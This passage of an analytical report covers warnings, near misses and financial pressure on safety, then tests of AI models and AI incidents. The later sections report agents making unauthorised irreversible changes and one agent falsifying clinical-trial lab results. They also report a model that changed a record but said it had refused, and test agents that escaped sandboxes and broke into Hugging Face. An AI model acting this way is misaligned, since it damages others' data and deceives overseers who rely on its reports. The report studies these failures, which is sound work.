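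The fault was real. In 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, missed a related fault, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and gave 154 of them wrong assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome.

It is unclear whether the Y2K bug would have caused a catastrophe. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that countries and small businesses that had prepared little did about as well as those that had prepared a lot. This is the right kind of comparison, but the groups differed in more than preparation. The countries that prepared little often depended less on computers, and they could use software that suppliers had already repaired for customers elsewhere. Small businesses could fix minor faults after they appeared, which a bank or power company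 could not safely do. The warning was probably right about critical systems and exaggerated about the rest.

Commercial pressure mostly favoured fixing the Year 2000 bug. Consultants and software suppliers earned money from the repairs, and a company that ignored the fault risked its own payroll and billing. Everybody also knew when the problem would arrive. Asbestos makers had none of these reasons to act quickly.

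### Ehrlich's famines

Some warnings prove clearly wrong. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade, including one in Bangladesh in 1974, killed millions at most, and the world's death rate fell.

Harvests grew quickly as farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. India's wheat crop rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. But plant breeders had developed these varieties before Ehrlich's book appeared, so the larger harvests are weak evidence that people prevented the disaster by heeding him. He had also written that the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes anyone started, so even a successful programme would count against his forecast.

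Acting on fears of overpopulation also did harm. India sterilised about 8 million people in 1976–77, many of them under coercion. It would be unfair to blame Ehrlich for the campaign, since those fears were much older than his book, but the campaign shows that precautions against an exaggerated danger can harm people as well as cost money.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would start with warnings rather than disasters. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews the closest attempt at this, a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur. He took 31 health warnings from someone else's 1977 catalogue of public controversies about technology and, using decades of later evidence, judged 18 valid and 13 not. Warnings were more often valid when the news reports of them came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign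 group. How hard journalists or campaigners had pushed a story made no difference to whether the warning was valid.

Mazur's sample includes false alarms, but it is limited to warnings that became public controversies. It would leave out an engineer's memo that was never made public, so the share among all warnings could be much lower than 18 in 31. The verdicts also depend on who is judging. The review counts the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner consider it unresolved.

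A better study would take every warning in a fixed period from a record made at the time, such as a regulator's log of complaints or a company's list of safety reports. One group of judges would decide from later evidence whether each danger was real, without knowing how the organisation responded. A second group would decide whether the organisation changed course in time, without knowing the outcome. For heeded warnings, the first group would need evidence that doesn't depend on a disaster, such as a fault found in testing, a comparison with people who took no precautions, or what happened after rules were relaxed. The study would also have to run long enough for slow dangers to show, since most of the harm from asbestos, for example, would not have been visible after ten years.

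Comparing companies with public agencies would take a large sample. Suppose companies ignore 60 per cent of true warnings and public agencies ignore 40 per cent. Researchers would need about 95 true warnings to each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If only 5 per cent of warnings are true, they would have to judge about 1,900 warnings to companies and another 1,900 to agencies.

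## Experiments and statistical studies of near misses and commercial pressure

Experimenters can choose who sees a danger sign and who doesn't, so they don't need to find a fair sample of old warnings. Statisticians can compare real firms' safety records in good and bad financial years. These studies test whether people discount a danger after escaping it, and whether financial pressure makes firms less safe. Neither method has yet measured how often firms heed warnings.

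### Lucky escapes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, argue that organisations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In one experiment, business students, NASA staff and space contractors judged Chris, a fictional manager in charge of launching an uncrewed spacecraft. Pressed for time, Chris had skipped a peer review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. Everyone read about the same decisions, but with one of three endings: the spacecraft worked; the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft could keep sending data because the sun happened to be in the right place; or the sun was in the wrong place and the mission failed.

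Participants rated Chris about as highly after the near miss as after the clean success, and lower after the failure. Yet Chris made the same decisions in all three cases, and the near miss had shown that the flaw was real.

A second experiment tested whether near misses also change what people do. Participants drove a simulated Mars rover and learned that a severe storm was almost certain, with a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the rover's wheels if they drove on. Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data, but only one group also read about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. As they and Peter Madsen recounted in the Harvard Business Review in 2011, three quarters of that group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Both groups said they knew the risk was 40 per cent, but the near misses seem to have made the storm feel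 less dangerous.

Whether this was a mistake depends on how much the drivers should have trusted the risk figure they were given. Suppose a driver thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 40 per cent or 10 per cent, and the rover has survived three storms. The chance of surviving all three is 0.6³, or 22 per cent, if the higher figure is right, and 0.9³, or 73 per cent, if the lower one is. The probability that the higher figure is right therefore falls from 50 to 23 per cent, and the average risk falls from 25 to 17 per cent. Engineers often face the same uncertainty because nobody can tell them the true failure rate. But a near miss that leaves evidence of a fault, such as the scorched O-rings found before the Challenger disaster, is a reason to feel less safe.

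Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect of a near miss on later decisions depends on how people interpret it. In scenarios about hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm, people who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. If this holds outside the laboratory, an engineer reporting a near miss should describe what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

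### Judging decisions by their outcomes

The ratings of Chris show outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, demonstrated it in five studies with undergraduates. In one case, a surgeon performs a heart operation that kills 8 per cent of patients but would give this man less pain and a longer life. Participants rated the decision higher if the patient survived, although they had all the information the surgeon had. Hindsight bias can't easily explain this, since the participants knew the odds. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

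The investment firm NewEdge Wealth describes another case, in which a man turns down a guaranteed $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, participants rated his choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The original medical experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both good and bad outcomes. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people, showed different outcomes to different people, and found the bias again.

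Outcome bias could influence who decides how to respond to warnings. Suppose 100 managers skip a safety check every year to finish on time, and each has a 10 per cent chance of an accident in any year. After five years, about 59 will have finished every project on time without an accident. A firm that promotes people on results will prefer these managers to careful ones who finished late, so its senior staff will be people who ignored warnings and had no accidents.

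### From the laboratory to the firm

Participants in these experiments did not risk losing a spacecraft or a job. They also decided alone and in minutes, whereas firms have engineers, reviews and months to argue. The NASA staff's answers suggest that experience doesn't remove the bias, but the staff were answering questions about a stranger's project.

Field evidence is mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened the state later that season. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of whether people who had prepared for Bertha would ignore the next warning. The study found no such "cry wolf" effect.

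*Airline Safety Improvement through Experience with Near-Misses*, by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, offers a closer test, covering American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to a news story from Georgetown University McDonough School of Business, airlines had fewer accidents after learning from earlier accidents and from near misses in which the danger was obvious, but did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger. This fits the experiments on interpretation and suggests that the rover result describes only some near misses.

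### Airlines' profits and accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined whether less profitable airlines have more accidents, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents per flight with its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not have lowered the margin. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and changes that affected all airlines in a given year.

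A margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 14 per cent fewer accidents to 1 per cent more.

The link between profits and safety became stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This counts against the explanation that the link comes from a fixed difference between airlines, such as good managers who achieve both. Something that changed over time, such as a new route network, could still have affected both profits and accidents.

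The link came mainly from smaller airlines. Among those with fewer than 75,000 flights a year, the same rise in margin was associated with 14 to 19 per cent fewer accidents, while the six largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this may be because regulators watch large airlines more closely, or because large airlines can borrow when profits fall. The difference between the size groups was not statistically significant for accidents, but it was for incidents (hazards that did no serious damage). Incident figures are less reliable because airlines that care about safety may report more incidents.

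A later study by Madsen found a different pattern in 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target. Each 10 per cent deviation from the target went with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. On this view, the most dangerous airline is one that can just reach its target by saving a little more. Rose's model assumed that the effect runs in one direction, so it could not have revealed a peak in accidents in the middle. The two studies disagree about airlines doing very badly, which Rose's results imply are the least safe. Madsen doubts that managers consciously cut safety to hit a target, so his view seems closer to Dekker's theory of drift than to the idea of the amoral calculator.

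### Airline deregulation

Until 1978 the US government controlled airlines' fares and routes. Rose explains in a later review that economists had argued that airlines unable to compete on price competed on service instead, and that people feared safety would suffer once price competition began. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes the lawyer Paul Stephen Dempsey, who claimed in 1990 that safety had suffered.

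Accident rates kept falling after deregulation. Rose estimated a separate accident risk for every year and found no increase after 1978, which is good evidence against a large effect. This is consistent with her finding about profits, because the effect she found is too small to notice against the falling trend. If deregulation had cut the average margin by 5 percentage points, her main estimate implies about 5 per cent more accidents. Accident rates were falling by about 7 per cent a year, so less than a year of that decline would have offset the increase.

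The falling rate also can't show what would have happened without deregulation, since aircraft and air traffic control improved throughout the period. Rose left out commuter airlines for lack of data, although they took over many short routes from the large carriers after 1978.

### Debt, cash and injuries at work

Injuries at work are far more common than plane crashes, so economists can measure smaller effects. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, combined official injury records with company accounts for 2002–2009. Their sample had 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 firms. In an average year, about 4 per cent of employees had an injury that needed more than first aid or kept them from normal work.

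Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time and found that when a firm's debt rose by one standard deviation (22 per cent of its assets), its injury rate was 5.6 per cent higher the next year. In an average workplace of 353 people, this means about 15.4 injuries a year instead of 14.6. Future debt did not predict injuries, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. But a firm may borrow because its business is changing in ways that also affect safety, and Cohn and Wardlaw caution that this comparison isn't strong evidence of a causal link.

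They therefore looked for events that changed a firm's cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

- In 2004 a temporary American tax cut let firms bring home foreign profits cheaply.
- In the 2007–2008 financial crisis, some firms happened to have a lot of debt falling due just as lenders stopped lending.
- Rising oil prices gave oil companies more money to spend on their other businesses.

Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries fell at firms that gained cash and rose at firms that lost it. The differences they measured after the tax cut and during the crisis were 2 to 3 per cent. Because the cash shocks were small, they scaled these differences up, calculating that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent.

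Each comparison has a weakness. In the crisis comparison, injury rates in the two groups were already moving differently before the crisis. The third comparison included only 19 oil companies, and matching workplaces within industries made the tax result statistically insignificant in one of two models. The three comparisons are unlikely to agree on the direction of the effect by chance, but its size is uncertain.

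Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that an injury costs the firm itself $99,000, for example in lost work and the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs. If so, firms short of cash may be forgoing precautions that would have saved them money overall, because they would have to pay for them before seeing the benefit. In Shavell's model, by contrast, a firm skimps on safety because others would bear the loss.

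Lenders can add to the pressure directly. When a firm breaks the terms of a loan, its creditors gain power over how it spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees then increase, and attributes this to cost-cutting. But firms that break loan terms are usually already in financial trouble, which could harm safety even without pressure from creditors.

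### Just meeting the forecast

Investors can punish a firm for missing analysts' profit forecasts by even a cent a share. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared firms that met or barely beat forecasts with firms that missed or comfortably beat them. It used over 35,000 yearly records from workplaces at 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* and an article reposted by MEC&F Expert Engineers.

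Injury rates were about 12 per cent higher in firms that only just met their targets, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 per cent. Injuries were more common where those firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision, or where employees produced more.

Firms that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries, as they should have if busy years were raising both profits and injuries. It is harder to rule out that firms straining to meet forecasts are also worse run in other ways, because nobody assigned firms to that group at random.

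In a summary of their research, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel suggest that managers lose sight of safety when a profit target is close. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and in firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. They think these conditions keep injuries on managers' minds. A manager who calculated the costs of injuries would respond to the same conditions, so the results don't show whether the neglect is deliberate.

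### When more money or new owners change safety

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world metal prices to study American mines. When a mine's product became more valuable, injuries and safety violations rose substantially, presumably because time spent on safety now meant giving up output that was worth more. But events that gave a mine extra cash without making its output more valuable reduced injuries. One mine's safety doesn't affect world prices, so this is stronger evidence of cause than most of the other studies offer. Booms also bring in new workers and longer hours, so managers neglecting safety may not explain all the extra injuries.

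Ownership also seems to affect safety. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found that safety in American coal mines got much worse under firms listed on the stock market, mainly in the mines whose productivity rose most. The paper attributes this partly to distant shareholders knowing less about a mine than its managers do, and partly to private owners having closer ties to the local community.

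Debt and the pursuit of profit do not always harm safety. Private-equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020; journal version 2021) linked 244 buyouts of listed American firms between 1997 and 2007 to injury records, and matched the workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. From the four years before a buyout to the four years after it, injuries per employee fell by 11 to 15 per cent relative to the comparison group.

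Inspectors also found 22 to 29 per cent fewer serious violations relative to the rate before the buyouts, so underreporting alone probably doesn't explain the fall in injuries. Job losses were concentrated in the safer workplaces, so cutting dangerous jobs doesn't seem to explain it either. The main reason to doubt that the buyouts caused the improvement is that buyers may pick firms that were about to improve anyway. Injury trends before the buyouts were similar in both groups, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

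The improvement was smaller after buyouts that involved more debt, in line with Cohn and Wardlaw's earlier result, although the estimate is imprecise. An earlier draft, *Private equity buyouts and workplace safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2018), reported no decline in injuries after buyouts of firms that were already private. That suggests injuries fell at formerly public firms because they no longer had to satisfy the stock market every quarter. Executives the researchers interviewed also credited closer monitoring. Private-equity owners want profit as much as shareholders do, so these results do not fit a simple contrast between money and safety. The harm seems to come from a shortage of cash, a deadline for results, or a chance to sell more right now.

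### How large the effect is

Most of these estimates link a substantial increase in financial pressure to roughly 5 to 15 per cent more injuries or accidents. American injury rates have fallen by about 0.25 percentage points a year for decades, so a 12 per cent increase on a rate of 4 per cent would undo roughly two years of progress. Increases of this size matter, but they are much smaller than we would expect if firms under pressure generally stopped looking after safety.

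However, an average can hide a few firms that become far more dangerous under pressure. If pressure tripled the injury rate at 5 per cent of firms and changed nothing at the others, the average would rise by 10 per cent.

These studies mostly measure sprains, cuts, falls and fractures, and catastrophes may have different causes. A firm can be good at preventing falls and still neglect to maintain its equipment. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, the year after the refinery recorded the lowest injury rate in its history. Cohn and Wardlaw cite the official investigators, who partly blamed cost-cutting that had left a worn valve in place.

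Researchers can't easily repeat these studies with catastrophes because there are too few. They would need more than 1,600 accidents in each of two groups with equal exposure to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent difference between them. The airlines Rose studied had only about 120 fatal accidents in 30 years. Her estimate was larger for fatal accidents than for all accidents, but less precise.

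Cohn and Wardlaw cite two studies of outcomes closer to severe harm. Nie and Zhao found more deaths in Chinese coal mining where firms had more debt. Georges Dionne and colleagues found some evidence that debt made airline accidents more likely, but only for airlines whose debts already exceeded their assets, which fits Shavell's model.

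## What controlled tests of AI models show about error rate and severity

Catastrophes at real firms are too rare for reliable statistics, but researchers can give an AI model the same task many times and then repeat the test with a more capable model. They can then measure how often errors happen and how severe they are while holding exposure fixed. Most of these studies gauge capability roughly, by a model's release date or its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts). Severity is always a score or a category because the tests cause no actual losses.

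### The severity of wrong answers

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to 21 "open-weight" language models, which anyone can download and run. Other language models scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4. The wrong year for a major event scores 2, for example, and a confidently invented court case scores 4. Wang then described each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

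log₁₀ N = a − b × m

Here N is the number of errors of severity m or more, a depends on the total number of errors, and b measures how quickly errors become rarer as severity increases. If b is 1, 10 per cent of the errors above any level are also above the level one point higher. If b is 0.5, about 32 per cent are, so a lower b means that a larger share of errors are severe.

Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word, larger ones tended to have lower b. The rank correlation between size and b was −0.56 for 14 models using the language models' scores, and Wang reports −0.86 for 11 models using human scores. (At −1, b would fall with every increase in size.) At face value, these correlations support the claim that errors become more severe as capability rises, but the largest dense model had only 36 billion parameters, and the results cover neither reasoning models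 nor the leading commercial ones.

The result also depends on where the tail begins. Wang's method used a separate cut-off for each model and measured b only from errors at or above it. With the same cut-off for every model, the correlation on the language models' scores changes sign, to +0.84 for errors of 1.5 or more and +0.79 for errors of 0.5 or more. Wang considers both patterns real and concludes that larger models make fewer small slips but that a higher share of their errors are catastrophic. However, the separate cut-offs may have produced the larger models' heavier tails. The cut-off was 3 for five of the six smallest dense models and 2.5 or lower for seven of the eight others. The scale stops at 4, so errors counted from 3 upwards can't spread far, which makes b look higher for the small models.

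The evidence from human raters is also limited. They checked only about 35 answers per model, and according to one appendix, testing the correlation on human scores alone is "not yet feasible", which contradicts the main text.

Wang's counts of severe errors are easier to interpret. The table shows them for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, converted to errors per million questions.

| Gemma 3 model | Severity 2 or more | 3 or more | 3.5 or more | 4 |
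|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 305,964 | 62,742 | 22,205 | 2,066 |
| 12 billion | 104,605 | 8,509 | 2,002 | 250 |
| 27 billion | 79,697 | 5,801 | 1,009 | 0 |

Severe errors became rarer at every level. Among errors scoring at least 3, the share scoring at least 3.5 fell from 35 to 17 per cent. The other dense models show a similar decline. Those with 3 to 4 billion parameters made roughly 14,000 to 63,000 errors of severity 3 or more per million questions, and those with 24 to 36 billion made 3,500 to 6,800.

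The size of this decline is uncertain. Wang scaled the counts up from about 4,000 questions, on which the largest Gemma 3 made only 23 errors of severity 3 or more. Two judge models were supposed to score each answer, but the second often failed to score the small models' answers, so there was no second score to moderate a harsh first one. In a pilot study, the judges also gave severe ratings to about five times as many answers as a human rater did.

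Wang's main claim is that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are. The leading example is weak evidence for this. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both erred on 58.6 per cent of questions and had different values of b (0.66 and 1.12), but each made about 17 errors of severity 3 or more in 4,000 questions. A simple comparison of severe errors gives better evidence, with significant differences in 58 pairs of similarly accurate models.

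Wang also tried to predict each model's severe errors on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The predictions were much too low for 17 of the 21 models and much too high for none. This is a reason not to rely on Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that an AI system could demonstrate its reliability on minor tasks before anyone gave it important ones.

### Agents that change records

An AI agent can do damage directly, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models 2,128 times on tasks in simulated company databases for customer service and IT support. After each run, an ordinary program rather than an AI judge compared the database with its original state. Damage meant an irreversible change outside the task, such as deleting a record from another case. In one task, an agent handling an IT change had to wait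 for an advisory board's approval. Going ahead without it counted as irreversible because resetting the record afterwards would not supply the missing approval.

The least capable model, Llama 3.1 8B, did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks. Four mid-sized models each did damage on 2 or 3, and the four most capable each did damage on 1. Most of the decline therefore comes from the difference between one small model and the rest.

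The number of tasks is also a poor measure of how often damage happens. All four of the most capable models did damage on the approval task. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable, did so in 5 of 32 runs, GPT-OSS-120B in 12 of 32, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 16. These samples are too small to rank the models, and Khurdi doesn't rank them, partly because the models ran on different companies' servers.

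Opus did damage in about 16 per cent of runs, so a single test would miss the problem 84 per cent of the time. Ten runs would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.84¹⁰) of producing damage at least once, and it would take about 18 to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5 per cent. But the estimate comes from only 32 runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 5 to 33 per cent. At the lower figure, ten runs would reveal the problem only 42 per cent of the time. If the rate is 16 per cent, a company that runs such a task 1,000 times a month should expect about 160 unauthorised changes, even if the model had passed a safety test.

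No model did damage in every run of any task, so Khurdi concludes that one-off audits can't certify an agent. That follows for tasks like these, but Khurdi designed them to cause damage some of the time, so they don't show how common random damage is in ordinary work. The Claude results are exploratory because Khurdi's preregistered plan left those models out of the main test. Like Wang's study, Khurdi's is a single-author preprint.

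In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made an unauthorised change and then reported that it had refused to make it. Khurdi's method detected this, but a grader who relied on the agent's own account would have recorded 12 safe refusals.

The kind of mistake may also change with capability. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios. The stronger models failed mainly by leaving out a necessary step, which accounted for 52 to 57 per cent of their failures, while weaker ones more often chose the wrong tool or repeated a useless action. The study did not measure severity, and an omission can be as harmful as a wrong action if the missing step was a safety check. Most of the authors work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent platforms used in the study.

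### Random and consistent errors

Khurdi's agents failed unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this becomes more typical as models improve, or whether capable models tend to make the same mistake every time. They generally gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. If the right answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 100. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has no bias but a variance of 100, so its mean squared error is also 100.

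Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the model that always answers 110 and 1 for the one that alternates. Suppose a much better model answers 97 half the time and 105 the other half. Its bias is 1 and its variance is 16, so its error is 17 and its error-incoherence is 0.94. A model can therefore become far more accurate while its errors become more incoherent.

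The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the open-weight Qwen3 family, on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, but difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Allowing more reasoning, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in most models.

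Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. Their errors were more coherent on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, although this last trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a wrong goal. That would weaken one argument for expecting catastrophe from capable AI, but accidents can also be catastrophic, and the study measured the consistency of errors, not their severity. Its tasks also had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would come to dominate as capability rises if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, as in Wiener's bottle factory.

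Random errors are easier to reduce than consistent ones because averaging several answers cancels some of the scatter. Averaging four independent answers cuts a variance of 100 to 25 but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's records.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each one five times on 165 general assistance tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.36. Over that period, accuracy rose substantially, but an overall reliability score that included consistency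 improved only a little.

### Breaking rules to reach a target

Rule-breaking indicates real damage more directly than inconsistency does. In the customer-service tasks, Rabanser and colleagues found that violations such as charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without authorisation were markedly less common with the newest models. An AI model judged most of the remaining violations to be of low or moderate severity.

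*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) added something like commercial pressure. Each of its 40 scenarios gives an agent a job, a set of rules and a performance target that gives it a reason to break the rules. In one, a clinical trial needs 50 patients, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One agent rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25 and described this as correcting the data.

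A version of the study updated with 2026 models covered 12 models. The share of runs in which they deliberately broke rules ranged from 0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, over 80 runs, to 63 per cent for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues also compared models from nine product families with their predecessors. The violation rate had risen in four families and fallen in five, but only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases. The rate rose from 6 to 21 per cent between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40 to 63 per cent between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Average severity, however, fell clearly in three families, including Gemini Pro.

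Every scenario had one version that ordered the agent to meet the target and another that gave only an incentive, by describing what depended on meeting it. Across all models, agents broke rules in about 34 per cent of cases with the order and 29 per cent with the incentive. Every version included the target, so the study can't show how much of the rule-breaking was due to pressure.

Ignorance of the rules seems to explain few of the violations. When the models later graded their own runs, they recognised between 61 and 96 per cent of their violations as unethical, although the grading instructions told them what to look for. The main scores also came from AI judges, and no human checked them. The four judges usually agreed on whether a run contained a violation, but they could all miss the same problems.

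### Separating capability from training

Some of the results seem to conflict partly because the studies measure different things.

| Study | What falls with capability | What rises with capability | What shows no clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Severe wrong answers per million questions | Weight of the upper tail, but only with a separate cut-off for each model | |
| Khurdi | Tasks with damage, from 7 to 1 of 20 | | Frequency of damage on the approval task |
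| Naik and colleagues | Share of failures from wrong or repeated actions | Share of failures from missing steps | |
| Hägele and colleagues | Total error | Random share of error on some of the hardest tasks | |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Rule violations in customer service | Variation between runs, in many larger models | |
| Li and colleagues | | | Rule violations under pressure: up in four families, down in five |

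Most of these comparisons confound capability with safety training. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have trained them more thoroughly to follow rules. Suppose greater capability alone would raise a model's violation rate from 20 to 30 per cent, but better safety training halves it. The new model breaks rules 15 per cent of the time, and a study comparing the two models would seem to show that capability makes agents safer. If the developer had neglected safety training, the same study would seem to show the opposite. Companies may also hold back capable models that do badly in safety tests, which would make the released models an unrepresentative sample.

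Training seems to have a large effect on how often models break rules. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke rules in 44 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in none, though both were leading models of the same period. Size had no consistent effect. The rate was higher in the larger of two GPT-OSS models (36 against 29 per cent) but lower in the larger of two Qwen3.6 models (29 against 44 per cent).

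Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, tested eight models on harmful requests and concluded that capability magnifies a model's existing safety or lack of it. For example, two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 74 and 27 per cent of the requests. The study is weak evidence about honest errors because the users in the test wanted to do harm. The paper's reference list also has unfinished entries, including one credited to "John Doe", which is a reason to doubt how carefully the paper was prepared.

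A cleaner experiment would train the same kind of model at several sizes with identical safety training, then vary the safety training at a fixed size. The comparisons within Gemma 3 and Qwen3 come closest, but they mostly involve answering questions rather than acting on anyone's records.

### Why severity in a test is not damage in the world

A severity score rates the error itself, but the damage also depends on what people do next. An invented court case scores 4 on Wang's scale whether the reader spots it at once or a lawyer cites it to a judge. Khurdi's ratings depend on which tool the agent used, not how often, so a run in which a Mistral model reassigned 189 cases it should have left alone still counted as low severity.

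The scales also limit how much worse one error can score than another. Rabanser and colleagues count a high-severity violation as four times as bad as a low-severity one, and the worst error on Wang's scale scores eight times as much as the mildest. In the nuclear record, Chernobyl and Fukushima outweigh all the other accidents combined. If a few AI errors similarly did most of the damage, these tests would not show it, because the scales would understate the worst errors and a few thousand runs would probably not include them.

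A more basic limitation is that every model in a test gets the same questions or the same database. Outside tests, people tend to give a more capable model bigger tasks, wider permissions and less supervision. Hägele and colleagues assume that failures become more severe as tasks grow in scope, but they don't test this.

The largest Gemma 3 model made about one-eleventh as many errors of severity 3 or more per question as the smallest. If people used it 20 times as much, it would make nearly twice as many of these errors in total. If they also relied on it for decisions where each error did five times as much damage, the total harm from these errors would be about nine times as high.

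Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Li and colleagues deliberately left loopholes in some of their simulated workplaces, and they warn against treating their results as estimates of how often agents misbehave in real use. A real company may have staff who would question 25 corrected laboratory results, or a backup to restore a deleted record.

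## What AI incidents show about damage outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations several times while under test. Both companies published detailed accounts, so readers can distinguish the damage the agents did from the damage they could have done. General counts of AI incidents are much less informative.

### What the databases count

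Two well-known collections of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Anyone can submit a case to the database for editors to check, and the first section's figure of 362 incidents in 2025 comes from it. The OECD monitor uses software to gather cases from the news. Both collections depend heavily on journalists, so an error at a famous company is more likely to appear in them than the same error at an obscure one. They also do not record exposure.

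Even dates and totals depend on choices that have little to do with safety. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, is dated 1 September, although the events took place between April and July. It is one entry, but the models broke into three organisations in six test runs, so someone else could reasonably count three or six incidents.

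According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the AI evaluation organisation METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. None was a catastrophe, but even if the 44 were a random sample, we could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 7 per cent of such incidents are catastrophic.

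### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test how well AI agents can exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, but meant to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out through flaws in a shared software service. They then found login details left exposed online by users of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July.

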